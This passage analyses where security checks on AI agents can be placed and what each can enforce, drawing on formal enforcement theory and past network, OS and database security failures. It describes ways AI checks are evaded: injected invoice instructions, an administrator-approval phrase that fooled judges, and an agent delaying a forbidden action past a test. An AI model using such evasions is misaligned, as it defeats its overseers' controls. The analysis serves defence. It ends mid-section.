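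Agents have also weakened part of the original argument about context. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described a longer phishing attack that includes searching social media, choosing targets, writing messages and using stolen passwords. They argued that none of these tasks is inherently malicious and that only the attacker's own software combines them into something harmful. But an agent that carries out the whole attack has access to every step, and the use of stolen passwords is hard to mistake for marketing. An attacker can hide the combination again by dividing the work among separate agents.

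Narayanan and Kapoor also object to relying on the model's judgement because the model would need extensive access to personal information to assess a user's intentions well. That access would violate least privilege, the security principle that each component should have only the access its job requires. A successful attacker could also steal the information. Trying to satisfy the knowledge premise can therefore make a failure of cooperation more damaging.

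*AI as Normal Technology* also extended the 2024 position from misuse to misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of its developer or user. It again places the primary defence downstream and expects human control to remain central. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that control is enough without alignment. Developments since then, such as the Visa pilot in which agents pay invoices, somewhat weaken the expectation that human control will remain central.

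### Harms that cannot be retried

AI agents also differ from the file transfer in what happens after a failed check. Saltzer and colleagues relied on retries there and in other cases, such as telephone exchanges, where engineers accepted occasionally losing a call because the caller would probably dial again if it mattered. But a company can't recover a stolen payment by trying again.

An imperfect early check is more valuable when a later check cannot undo the error. If an agent makes 10,000 payments and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong account, a later audit may find all ten errors without recovering any money. A check before payment that catches nine of the ten would reduce the loss to one payment. In 10,000 file transfers with the same failure rate, an equally good early check would reduce the number of retries from about ten to about one, but a final checksum and retry would deliver the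 files intact either way.

When nobody can undo an effect, incomplete checks determine how much harm occurs, as well as improving performance. The component with the most complete knowledge may get that knowledge too late to prevent harm, as when a buyer pays for goods in advance. A designer may then prefer a component that knows less but can act before the payment.

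## What a check can enforce, given what it can see

A check has to allow or block an action based on what it observes. If an honest payment and a fraudulent one look identical to the check, it must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Better software does not remove this limit. A check also has to decide before the outcome is known, and some questions about programs have no general solution.

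### The observation limit

Let w be a full history of the system and the world, pumps included, and let h(w) be what a layer has observed of that history when it has to decide. Let P be the set of histories that satisfy the property. A check at that layer can enforce P exactly, stopping every violation and nothing else, only if any two histories that look alike are both acceptable or both unacceptable:

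h(w) = h(w′) ⇒ (w ∈ P ⇔ w′ ∈ P)

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves this condition for a gatekeeper that judges programs by simplified descriptions. Conversely, if no description covers both a permitted and a forbidden program, every description has a correct label, although the gatekeeper may be unable to compute it.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes two reasons an enforcement mechanism can fail. If it can't observe the events that matter, no other mechanism with the same observations will succeed. If it only lacks the computing power to reach the right conclusion, a different mechanism might succeed.

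Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested AI judges on 123 pairs of tool calls. The two calls in each pair were byte-for-byte identical, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from text returned by a tool, which an attacker could have written. A check that reads only the call can do no better than chance at picking out the unauthorised one. When Ray gave three language models the context as well, only the largest did much better than chance. It had 7 billion parameters and rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56%, and one with half a billion scored 50%.

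### The cost of incomplete information

When the same observation can come from good and bad cases, the check has to accept some errors. Suppose that B(o) bad cases and G(o) good ones produce the observation o, that each missed bad case costs m, and that each blocked good case costs b. Allowing everything that looks like o costs m·B(o), and blocking it all costs b·G(o). The check can choose separately for each observation, so its lowest achievable cost is

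C = Σₒ min( m·B(o), b·G(o) )

Deciding at random can't improve on this, because the expected cost of a random choice lies between the two fixed ones.

Suppose the invoice agent attempts 10,000 payments, 50 of them bad. Missing a bad payment counts as a loss of 20 and blocking a good one as a loss of 1, so blocking a group of payments is worthwhile if more than one in 21, or about 4.8%, is bad. The table compares three places for the check.

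| Place | Observation | Payments | Bad | Cost of allowing all | Cost of blocking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer | Encrypted connection | 10,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 9,950 |
| Tool interface | Unknown payee | 400 | 40 | 800 | 360 |
| Tool interface | Known payee | 9,600 | 10 | 200 | 9,590 |
| Delivery records | Unmatched invoice | 60 | 48 | 960 | 12 |
| Delivery records | Matched invoice | 9,940 | 2 | 40 | 9,938 |

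At the network layer, all connections look the same, so the best policy is to allow them all, which costs 1,000, the same as having no check. At the tool interface, the check can block unknown payees and allow known ones, which costs 360 + 200 = 560. With delivery records, it can block unmatched invoices and allow the rest, which costs 12 + 40 = 52 because it still blocks twelve good payments and misses two bad ones.

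No analysis of the 10,000 identical connections could bring the cost below 1,000. Ray proves more generally that any fixed information has a best achievable trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, which no combination of judges using that information can beat. More detailed information never makes the trade-off worse, because a check can ignore the extra detail, but it may not help. For example, sorting the known payees by day of the week would not lower the cost if every day's share of bad payments stayed below 4.8%.

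The best policy also depends on the cost of missing a bad payment. If that cost were 200 instead of 20, the network layer's cheapest policy would be to block all 10,000 payments. Ray found something similar when calibrating 23 AI judges on short instructions, some harmless and some from attacks. With a 5% limit on missed attacks, the procedure set every judge to block everything, partly because the test contained only 35 attacks, too few to support such a strict guarantee. With a 10% limit, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

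### When the attacker or the agent adapts

The numbers in the table assume that nobody reacts to the check. Suppose an attacker learns that the tool interface blocks unknown payees and moves all 50 bad payments to known ones, perhaps by taking over the accounts of real suppliers. The unknown group now has 360 payments, all good, and the known group has 9,640, of which 50 are bad. If the check keeps its old rule, it blocks the 360 good payments and misses every bad one, at a cost of 1,360, which is worse than having no check. The best rule is now to allow everything, which costs 1,000, so the tool interface no longer has an advantage over the network layer.

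The delivery records still give a cost of 52, as long as the change of payee doesn't affect which invoices match. An attacker who could add false receipts would remove that advantage too. So a designer has to consider both how well an observation separates good cases from bad ones today and how easily an attacker could change it while still causing the same harm.

Changing what an AI judge sees can be easy. Ray left the underlying request unchanged but added a short phrase to the text the judges read, claiming an administrator's prior approval. With the blocking threshold fixed, the rate of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

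A check's small weaknesses add up over a long task. Suppose a check keeps the chance of an unsafe run below δ in ordinary conditions, and an attacker can raise the check's chance of missing a violation by at most η at each of H steps. Ray proves that the chance of an unsafe run is at most δ + Hη. With δ at 1%, η at one percentage point and 20 steps, the upper bound rises from 1% to 21%.

The agent may also change its behavior in response to the check without an attacker's help. After a refusal, one agent might stop while another tries a different forbidden action, even if both behaved identically without a check. Records of unchecked runs therefore can't show how well a check will work. Ray reran an agent on 949 tasks with a check in place. A strict check reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 but blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A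 more lenient check blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, which was not a statistically significant reduction. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient check and 22 succeeded only with it.

### Deciding before the outcome is known

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it. Such a monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only conditions that each run meets or fails independently of other runs. It has no information about future steps, so it can't allow an unacceptable beginning on the grounds that later steps might correct it. It must also halt a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must have occurred by some definite point in the run.

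Computer scientists call conditions of this kind safety properties, a much narrower term than AI safety. A condition is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can satisfy it. Schneider proved that monitors that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties.

One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs just two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program on any attempt to send in the second state. The rule is fully enforced only if its definition of sending covers every way a message could leave.

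The rule "pay only after the database shows a matching receipt" is a safety property, because a payment without a receipt breaks it at once. But if the company pays in advance, the rule becomes "every payment is eventually followed by delivery". No finite record can show a violation, since the pumps might still arrive later. Schneider discusses a similar case, in which a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except provide the service, but can't make the seller provide it.

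A requirement with a deadline, such as "delivery within 30 days of payment", is a safety property because it is violated at a specific time, the end of day 30. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the agent, because time continues to pass. Schneider makes the same point about limits on how many seconds a user may wait. Being a safety property is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be enforceable by halting. Hamlen and colleagues later corrected earlier work that had treated safety properties as exactly the class these monitors can enforce.

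Ray adapts the theorem to checks that approve or refuse an agent's tool calls. If such a check gets reliable answers to the factual questions in a policy, it can enforce exactly the safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise, except for a policy that no run satisfies. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments. The check can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total, and it can stop all messages after the user withdraws permission by storing one fact. But to enforce a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, it must rely on a fallible judge to decide whether a text contains personal information.

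### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more if it can edit a program's actions as well as halt them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, described monitors that can suppress an action or insert a new one. Their later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the analysis to programs that may run forever. The monitor holds back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then releases them together once the series is acceptable, much as a database handles a transaction.

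A monitor can enforce the rule that any run that does anything must eventually write an audit record, even though this rule isn't a safety property. It holds every action until the program writes the record. More generally, this method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. The monitor must also be able to decide whether each finite beginning is acceptable, and doing nothing must count as acceptable.

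The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens isn't a renewal property if there are several files. A program can keep opening a new file before it closes the previous one, so it closes every file eventually but never reaches a moment when all its files are closed. A monitor that waited for such a moment would hold the program's actions back forever.

Effects in the world are harder to hold back than operations inside a computer. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email shouldn't have been sent. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An editing monitor can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation comes, but a check that must approve or refuse each payment immediately can't.

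A company that buys on credit can use this method by queuing payments until the receipts arrive. But if the supplier ships only after payment, the pumps won't ship while the payment is held.

### Properties that one run cannot reveal

Suppose the invoice agent also negotiates prices and has a confidential quote from a rival supplier. It offers $18,000 for the pumps. Whether this offer reveals the quote depends on what the agent would have offered if the quote had been different. An agent that always offers 10% below the list price reveals nothing about the quote, while one that always offers $500 less than the quote reveals it to anyone who knows that rule. Both agents could send the same message, so even a perfect record of the negotiation wouldn't show whether the offer revealed the quote.

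*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of properties that can't be checked one run at a time. It treats a system as the set of all its possible runs. An ordinary property specifies which runs are acceptable, and a hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are. For example, one form of noninterference, a standard definition of confidentiality, requires that for every run t of a system there is another run t′ that has no secret inputs but looks the same to an outsider. Observing t alone can't establish whether t′ exists. A limit of one second on the average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

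Removing some of a system's possible runs can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. It satisfies a policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret does nothing the original couldn't do, but it violates the policy.

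A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is such a rule, but it also blocks harmless messages. In the negotiation, it would stop the agent from making any offer after it read the rival's quote.

### What Rice's theorem excludes

A check that inspects a program before it runs also can't always determine what the program will do, even if it has the complete code. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it.

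The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. From any program M, we can build a new program that runs M and makes a forbidden payment if M ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones would also solve the halting problem. Hamlen and colleagues find that the policies enforceable by inspecting programs in advance are exactly those for which an algorithm can always decide whether a program complies.

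*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents. McCann, who works for Mashin, a company that builds AI workflow software, argues that nobody can govern agents reliably by predicting what arbitrary programs will do. That follows from the theorem, but McCann also presents the theorem as a limit on monitors that watch programs run and on filters that examine single outputs. A monitor that intercepts each payment request and compares it with a list doesn't have to predict anything. Filters have serious problems with the meaning of text, but not because of Rice's theorem, which concerns the behaviour of programs.

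McCann's own solution avoids the theorem by checking programs' requests instead of the programs themselves. The check doesn't restrict what programs compute, but they can affect the world only by sending structured requests. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) proves with a computer proof checker that such checks always reach an answer and that designers can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The proof covers an abstract model, so it doesn't guarantee that an installed program follows the model. It also assumes complete mediation.

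Another approach is to restrict the policy language. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a language, built on the proof checker Lean, for writing policies on agents' tool calls. Its rules can refer to the proposed call, its arguments, recorded facts and earlier events. For example, a rule can require that an order belong to the logged-in customer, or that the agent make a change at most once, even if it retries after an unclear reply. The system runs the same definitions that its proofs cover, and it checks those proofs when the policy is built, so no call has to wait for a new proof.

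Policies can become too complicated to analyse. Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether it would ever block anything. A more limited language, in which counters only increase and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, avoids this problem and can still express spending limits and withdrawn permissions.

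A check can also take any program as input and reject those it can't prove safe. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to its kernel. Such a check rejects some safe programs, but it doesn't have to decide correctly for every program whether it is safe, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

### The impossibility results of 2025 and 2026

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. The result depends on strict definitions. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. A system is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

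In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the AI system about whether the program itself will always stop. If the answer is yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops immediately. An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can't give the correct answer.

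A single such program disqualifies a system from reasoning at human level in this sense. The theorem doesn't show that the system would fail on ordinary programs, and a cautious checker could decline to approve an occasional program with little loss. The human proof also assumes that the system is accurate, so it fails if people have trusted the system wrongly. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser versions of the three qualities may be compatible and useful.

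Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can be in any general-purpose language and have no limit on time or memory. Under these assumptions, the two rulebooks can't both be complete for any of three rules:

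- If a program must never perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation by running the program, but it can't confirm the safety of every safe program.
- If a program's published output must not depend on a secret, no rulebook can cover all the compliant programs or all the violations.
- If a program must eventually answer every request, both rulebooks are again incomplete.

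The reason is similar to Schneider's. Finite evidence can establish only what a finite record of behaviour settles, and no such record can show that a program never does something or always eventually does it. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, is true.

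A time limit makes these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, an always-correct check takes about as much work as running them for the full time. The proof uses a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. A faster check must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. This is weak evidence about AI agents, which don't write code at random. An agent that wanted to get past the gatekeeper could delay the forbidden action until after the test.

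An operator can avoid most of this difficulty by giving up on classifying every program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable set A that includes the programs it is obliged to admit, O, and contains only permitted ones, P:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

If the obligations are modest, A can be simple. The invoice agent may not need to run its own code, so A could contain only payment requests with a listed supplier, an invoice number and an amount below a limit. If the agent does need to write code, the operator can run that code in a sandbox that blocks forbidden actions as they occur, so nobody has to predict them.

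However, a very simple rule can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible program in some tiny models and admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. This rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 72% to 47% as the models grew from three internal states to five.

These theorems don't change the case of the missing pumps. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has the rule and can read the whole program, so its only difficulty is computation. A company can easily check whether an invoice matches a receipt, but if a clerk signed for an empty pallet, more computation on the same records won't reveal it.

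## What failures in network, operating-system and application security show

A check can have access to enough information and still fail. Conventional computer security has a long record of such failures, many of them caused by a difference between what the check examined and what another component then did. This record is relevant to AI agents because the designers of these checks also had to assume that the program or the sender might be hostile.

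### Two interpretations of the same traffic

A network intrusion detector copies passing packets and raises an alarm if they look like an attack. It usually searches them for text that known attacks contain. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that the detector and the receiving computer can reconstruct different text from the same packets.

Packets can arrive out of order, damaged or more than once. The receiving computer discards some and puts the rest in order. To reconstruct the same message, the detector has to predict which packets the receiver will keep. If it keeps one that the receiver discards, its copy contains extra data, such as ATXTACK instead of ATTACK, and a search for ATTACK fails. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In the opposite case, evasion, the detector discards a packet that the receiver keeps, which leaves a gap in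 the detector's copy. Making the detector stricter about what it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier.

Some of these differences were ordinary bugs. Three of the four products that Ptacek and Newsham tested apparently failed to verify some packet checksums, so they kept damaged packets that most computers would discard. But even a detector without bugs can't always predict which data the receiving computer will keep. If two packets contain different data for the same position in a message, some operating systems keep the earlier version and others keep the later one. A computer that has run out of memory also discards packets it would normally keep. The traffic is the same either way, so the detector needs a second source of information about the receiving computer.

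The four products were among the most popular on the market. Ptacek and Newsham sent a known attack on web servers to a real computer while each product monitored the network. All four raised an alarm when the attack came in ordinary packets, but none did when the sender split those packets into smaller fragments, which the receiving computer could reassemble.

These detectors only monitored traffic, so if one crashed or fell behind, the traffic continued unchecked. They were also easier to overload than the computers they protected, because each had to reproduce the work of many machines. Some products could block the apparent source of an attack, but an attacker could forge the source address to make the detector cut a company off from a service it needed.

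The same mismatch can occur wherever one program checks a message and another acts on it. For example, a filter might interpret an AI agent's command differently from the program that runs it.

### Opening encrypted connections

Encryption hides the text that a network detector needs. Many companies therefore install a middlebox, a device between their staff and the Internet that opens encrypted web connections and inspects them. Some antivirus programs do the same on a single computer. The method has three steps:

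1. An administrator changes the settings on each employee's computer so that the browser accepts identity certificates issued by the middlebox.
2. When the employee visits a website, the middlebox answers in the website's place, with a certificate it has made for that site's name.
3. The middlebox decrypts and inspects the data, and sends it on to the real website over a second encrypted connection.

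The browser can now check only its own connection to the middlebox. It doesn't receive the website's real certificate, and it can't control the encryption between the middlebox and the website. The employee is as safe as before only if the middlebox checks the certificate and secures that connection as well as the browser would have.

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured how often that was true. A browser starts an encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods and options it supports, and each browser family has a characteristic list. If a website receives a list that doesn't fit the browser named in the request, other software has probably intercepted the connection.

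The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016 to the servers that update the Firefox browser, a set of popular shopping sites, and Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. They compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the browser would have provided by itself. They rated a connection as severely broken if an attacker on the route could intercept and decrypt it.

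| Connections to | Intercepted | Of those, more secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, identified middleboxes only | – | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The Cloudflare figures are the least certain, because connections from automated programs that give a false browser name can look intercepted. Where interception improved security, it did so by protecting people with older browsers.

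Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products directly. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate middleboxes weakened connections, and five introduced severe flaws. One of the five didn't check websites' certificates, so it would have accepted an impostor. The only middlebox that didn't weaken connections copied the browser's list of encryption methods. Of 20 antivirus and similar products, 18 weakened connections. Bursztein, one of the researchers, concludes in a summary, *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* (2017), that interception products most often weaken encryption. Most products did so in the laboratory, but at the shopping sites and Cloudflare, fewer than half of the intercepted connections were less secure.

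The study shows that adding a check can damage a protection that already worked. It doesn't establish whether a company was safer overall without a middlebox, because it measured the quality of the encryption and not how many malicious files the products stopped.

Like the faulty M.I.T. gateway, a middlebox exposes data inside the machine even though the links on both sides are protected. Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus companies to reconsider interception, because antivirus software runs on the user's computer and can already read web pages after the browser decrypts them. A check after decryption can inspect the same content without replacing the browser's encryption.

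### Arguments that change after the check

Operating systems let a program use most of the files and connections that belong to the person running it, which is a problem if the program is untrustworthy. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of a web browser that opened documents with a viewer called Ghostscript, which let a document read and write other files and start programs.

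One remedy is a system-call wrapper, which intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and rejects those that break a policy. Many wrappers had a flaw in how they read a request, though they seem ideally placed to check it.

A program's request to open a file contains the memory address where the file's name is stored, rather than the name itself. The wrapper reads the name at that address and approves it, and then the kernel reads the name there again. If another part of the program has changed the name in the meantime, the kernel opens a file that the wrapper never approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

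In *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), Watson tested three wrapper systems for the flaw and broke the protection in all of them. One came with 23 wrappers for Unix systems, of which 16 were vulnerable. Some of the flaws affected logs instead of permissions, so the log recorded one command while the computer ran another.

The wrappers that Watson lists as sound relied on information that the program couldn't change after the check. One blocked all privileged operations by consulting the kernel's record of the program's privileges. Others used only the number that identifies the type of system call, and the wrapper and the kernel share a single copy of that number.

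Watson notes that wrappers look like a reference monitor, a standard 1970s design for a check that nobody can tamper with or bypass and that is small enough to analyse. The vulnerable wrappers ran inside the kernel's protected area and intercepted every relevant call, but this did not make them secure, because the check and the operation were separate steps that used separate copies of the data.

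Garfinkel had described the problem in 2003 in *Traps and Pitfalls*, after building several versions of Janus, a wrapper-based sandbox. Garfinkel proposed copying the file name into the kernel's memory first and having both the check and the kernel use that copy. This prevents anyone from changing the name after the check, but on Unix a file name can be a link to another file, and somebody can still redirect the link. Watson preferred to move the checks into the kernel, next to the operations they control. The kernel can then lock the file or process so that nothing changes until the operation is finished. Linux and several other systems have adopted this approach, although Watson warns that it makes such flaws avoidable but does not eliminate them.

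Garfinkel also found mistakes unrelated to timing. Janus kept its own record of each network connection's type, because a policy might allow one type and forbid another. Unix lets a program reassign a connection's number to a different connection, but Janus didn't update its record when this happened. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. This was the same kind of failure as the network detector's, since the same number could refer to one connection in Janus's record and another in the kernel. Garfinkel fixed it by having Janus get the type from the kernel.

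Other routes avoided the checks altogether. A program that can't open files can still create one by crashing, because Unix may save the contents of a crashed program's memory to disk. Two programs can also pass open files to each other. If one can read secret data and the other can use the network, together they can leak data that neither could leak alone.

A sandbox can also cause harm by refusing a request. Some programs start with full privileges and then ask the kernel to reduce them. Garfinkel found several common server programs that didn't check whether this request had succeeded. If the sandbox refuses it, such a program keeps running with privileges it was supposed to give up.

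These problems were still present in 2025, when Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou examined recent interception tools in *Clair Obscur*. They found that earlier designs couldn't reliably intercept every system call and that some could corrupt the program they monitored. Proposals such as *ClawLess*, which intercepts AI agents' system calls, therefore depend heavily on how the interception works.

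### Watching a computer from underneath

A check inside an operating system has plenty of information about what happens on the computer, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can switch it off. A check on the network is harder to attack but has far less of this information. Garfinkel and Rosenblum tried to combine the advantages of both in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003).

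The detector Livewire checked an operating system running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer created and controlled by software called a virtual machine monitor. Livewire ran outside the virtual machine. It could read all of the machine's memory, processor state and disk contents, but programs inside the machine couldn't alter Livewire. If Livewire failed, the monitor could pause the virtual machine until Livewire restarted, so the machine didn't have to run unchecked.

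Livewire had access to every byte, so its semantic gap came entirely from interpretation. Its policies concerned files and running programs, which the hardware doesn't represent as such. To find the running programs, it relied on details of where that particular operating system kept its list of them and how to interpret the entries. An intruder who controlled the operating system could change the list or its format, and Livewire would then misinterpret an accurate copy of the memory.

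Checks that relied less on the operating system's structures were more robust. Livewire could still search the whole memory for known malicious code. It could also keep the network card from collecting traffic meant for other computers, because the virtual machine monitor controls the card whatever the operating system does. For a similar reason, a monitor can record every outside input and its exact timing, which is enough to replay everything the virtual machine did. The recording needs no information about files or programs, but anyone who wants to know which program stole a password still has to interpret the replay.

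Garfinkel and Rosenblum assumed in their design that the virtual machine monitor is secure. They argued that this was realistic because a monitor has a much simpler job than an operating system, and researchers had built some in about 30,000 lines of code. They recognised that adding inspection features to the monitor could introduce new bugs.

### Text that becomes a command

Many applications store their data in a database and retrieve it with queries, commands written in a language such as SQL. Suppose an accounts program lets staff search for a supplier by name. A simple version inserts the typed name into the command and sends the database the result as a single piece of text. The database can't distinguish the programmer's words from the user's, so a carefully written "name" can change what the command does.

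For years programmers tried to prevent this by filtering the user's text for suspicious characters and words. But a filter can't always tell an attack from an unusual name by looking at the text. For example, an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text in SQL, but it also occurs in names such as O'Brien. Blocking apostrophes would reject a real supplier, so a filter that accepts such names has to rely on other signs. Databases also differ in how they treat special characters and comments, so a filter can misjudge a query just as a network detector misjudges a message.

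Parameterised queries remove the ambiguity between commands and data. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the user's text, such as a name, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the name separately, and the database treats it as a name even if it looks like a command. Nobody has to recognise attacks, because the user's text can no longer alter the structure.

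This protection works only where programmers use it, and it doesn't check whether the user should have access to that supplier's records.

Prompt injection has a similar cause. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text. Developers can label some of the text as data, but the model may still follow instructions in it, whereas a database guarantees that it won't run a parameter as a command.

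### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a failure in which every permission check returned the correct result. It happened at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records.

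A customer could also name a file for the compiler to write extra output to. One customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote billing records that the customer had no permission to change.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and used the wrong one. It should have written the statistics with its own authority and the extra output with the customer's. The operating system received only a file name and the identity of the requesting program, so it couldn't check whose purpose the request served.

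Adding a rule to the compiler against writing to the billing file would have fixed only that case. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. A customer who wants extra output then gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers can't direct output to the billing file this way because they don't have a capability for that file.

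An AI agent with access to a company's bank account can become a confused deputy. A dishonest supplier can't order a payment, but may cause the agent to order one by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The bank then receives a valid request from an authorised customer. Ray isolated this problem using pairs of identical tool calls.

Capabilities can limit the damage. If the agent has permission to pay only one listed supplier, up to $20,000, an instruction in the invoice can't send the money elsewhere or raise the payment above that limit. But the permission still allows the agent to pay that supplier for pumps that never arrived.

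### What successful checks have in common

Some checks in conventional computing have worked very well against uncooperative programs. Memory protection, which stops one program from reading or changing another's memory, is probably the most widely used. For each program, the kernel keeps a table of the memory that program may use, and the program can't edit the table. The processor consults the table on every memory access, and the access fails if the address isn't there. Moon and Varshney use memory protection as a model for AI containment because it isolates programs from each other whatever they try to do.

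The evidence is even stronger for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that controls access with capabilities. In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. Later proofs showed that a kernel that meets this specification keeps programs from changing or reading data without permission, if the system's capabilities are set up correctly. These proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they don't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations.

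These checks, like parameterised queries, may have succeeded because each enforces a property defined at its own layer. The processor's tables define which memory a program may use. The seL4 kernel defines what a capability permits, and the database defines where a parameter begins and ends. None of these checks has to predict how another component will interpret data.

Most of the failures fit this explanation. The network detector had to predict what the receiving computer would do with a packet, the text filter had to predict how the database would parse a query, and the vulnerable wrappers relied on the kernel reading the same file name they had checked. The exceptions within those systems fit too. Watson's sound wrappers used the kernel's own information, and Livewire's control over the network card didn't depend on the operating system above it.

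Even a check that enforces a property of its own layer can fail because of a bug. The Linux kernel assigns administrator privileges and has all the information it needs to prevent ordinary programs from gaining them, but Copy Fail, a bug disclosed in 2026, let programs do so. Moon and Varshney use it to illustrate the difference between software that experts have audited and software that somebody has proved correct. The small size of seL4 was important to proving it correct, since a proof of the whole Linux kernel, with its tens of millions of lines, would be a much larger task. Middleboxes also had bugs of this kind. A middlebox receives the website's certificate and has everything it needs to verify it, but several products did so badly or not at all.

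A system can also perfectly enforce the wrong property. Tymshare's operating system let only authorised programs write to the directory, but the company needed a rule about the customer the program was writing for. The operating system could enforce such a rule only once capabilities made the customer's authority part of the request.

Capabilities also show that a designer can sometimes move a property to a layer that can enforce it. Parameterised queries do this by marking which text the database should treat as data, and Garfinkel's copied file names do it by making the check and the kernel use the same value. A network device can do something similar by rejecting or rewriting ambiguous traffic, so that the receiving computer can interpret what it receives in only one way. Each of these changes requires control over the interface between two components, which a passive detector doesn't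 have.

For the invoice agent, this method can secure much of the software. A kernel like seL4 could ensure that only the payment tool has the bank password and that the agent can reach the bank only through that tool. The tool could copy the payee and amount, check the copy, and send that same copy to the bank. The agent could not then avoid the check or change the payment after approval. But the tool could still approve a payment based on a false goods receipt.

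## Checks in hardware and firmware

A chip can enforce some AI rules, such as a limit on the number of operations it performs or a ban on unsigned firmware, the same way it enforces memory protection. These checks are appealing largely because an AI agent that took over every program on a machine still couldn't rewire the chip.

### What a chip can observe

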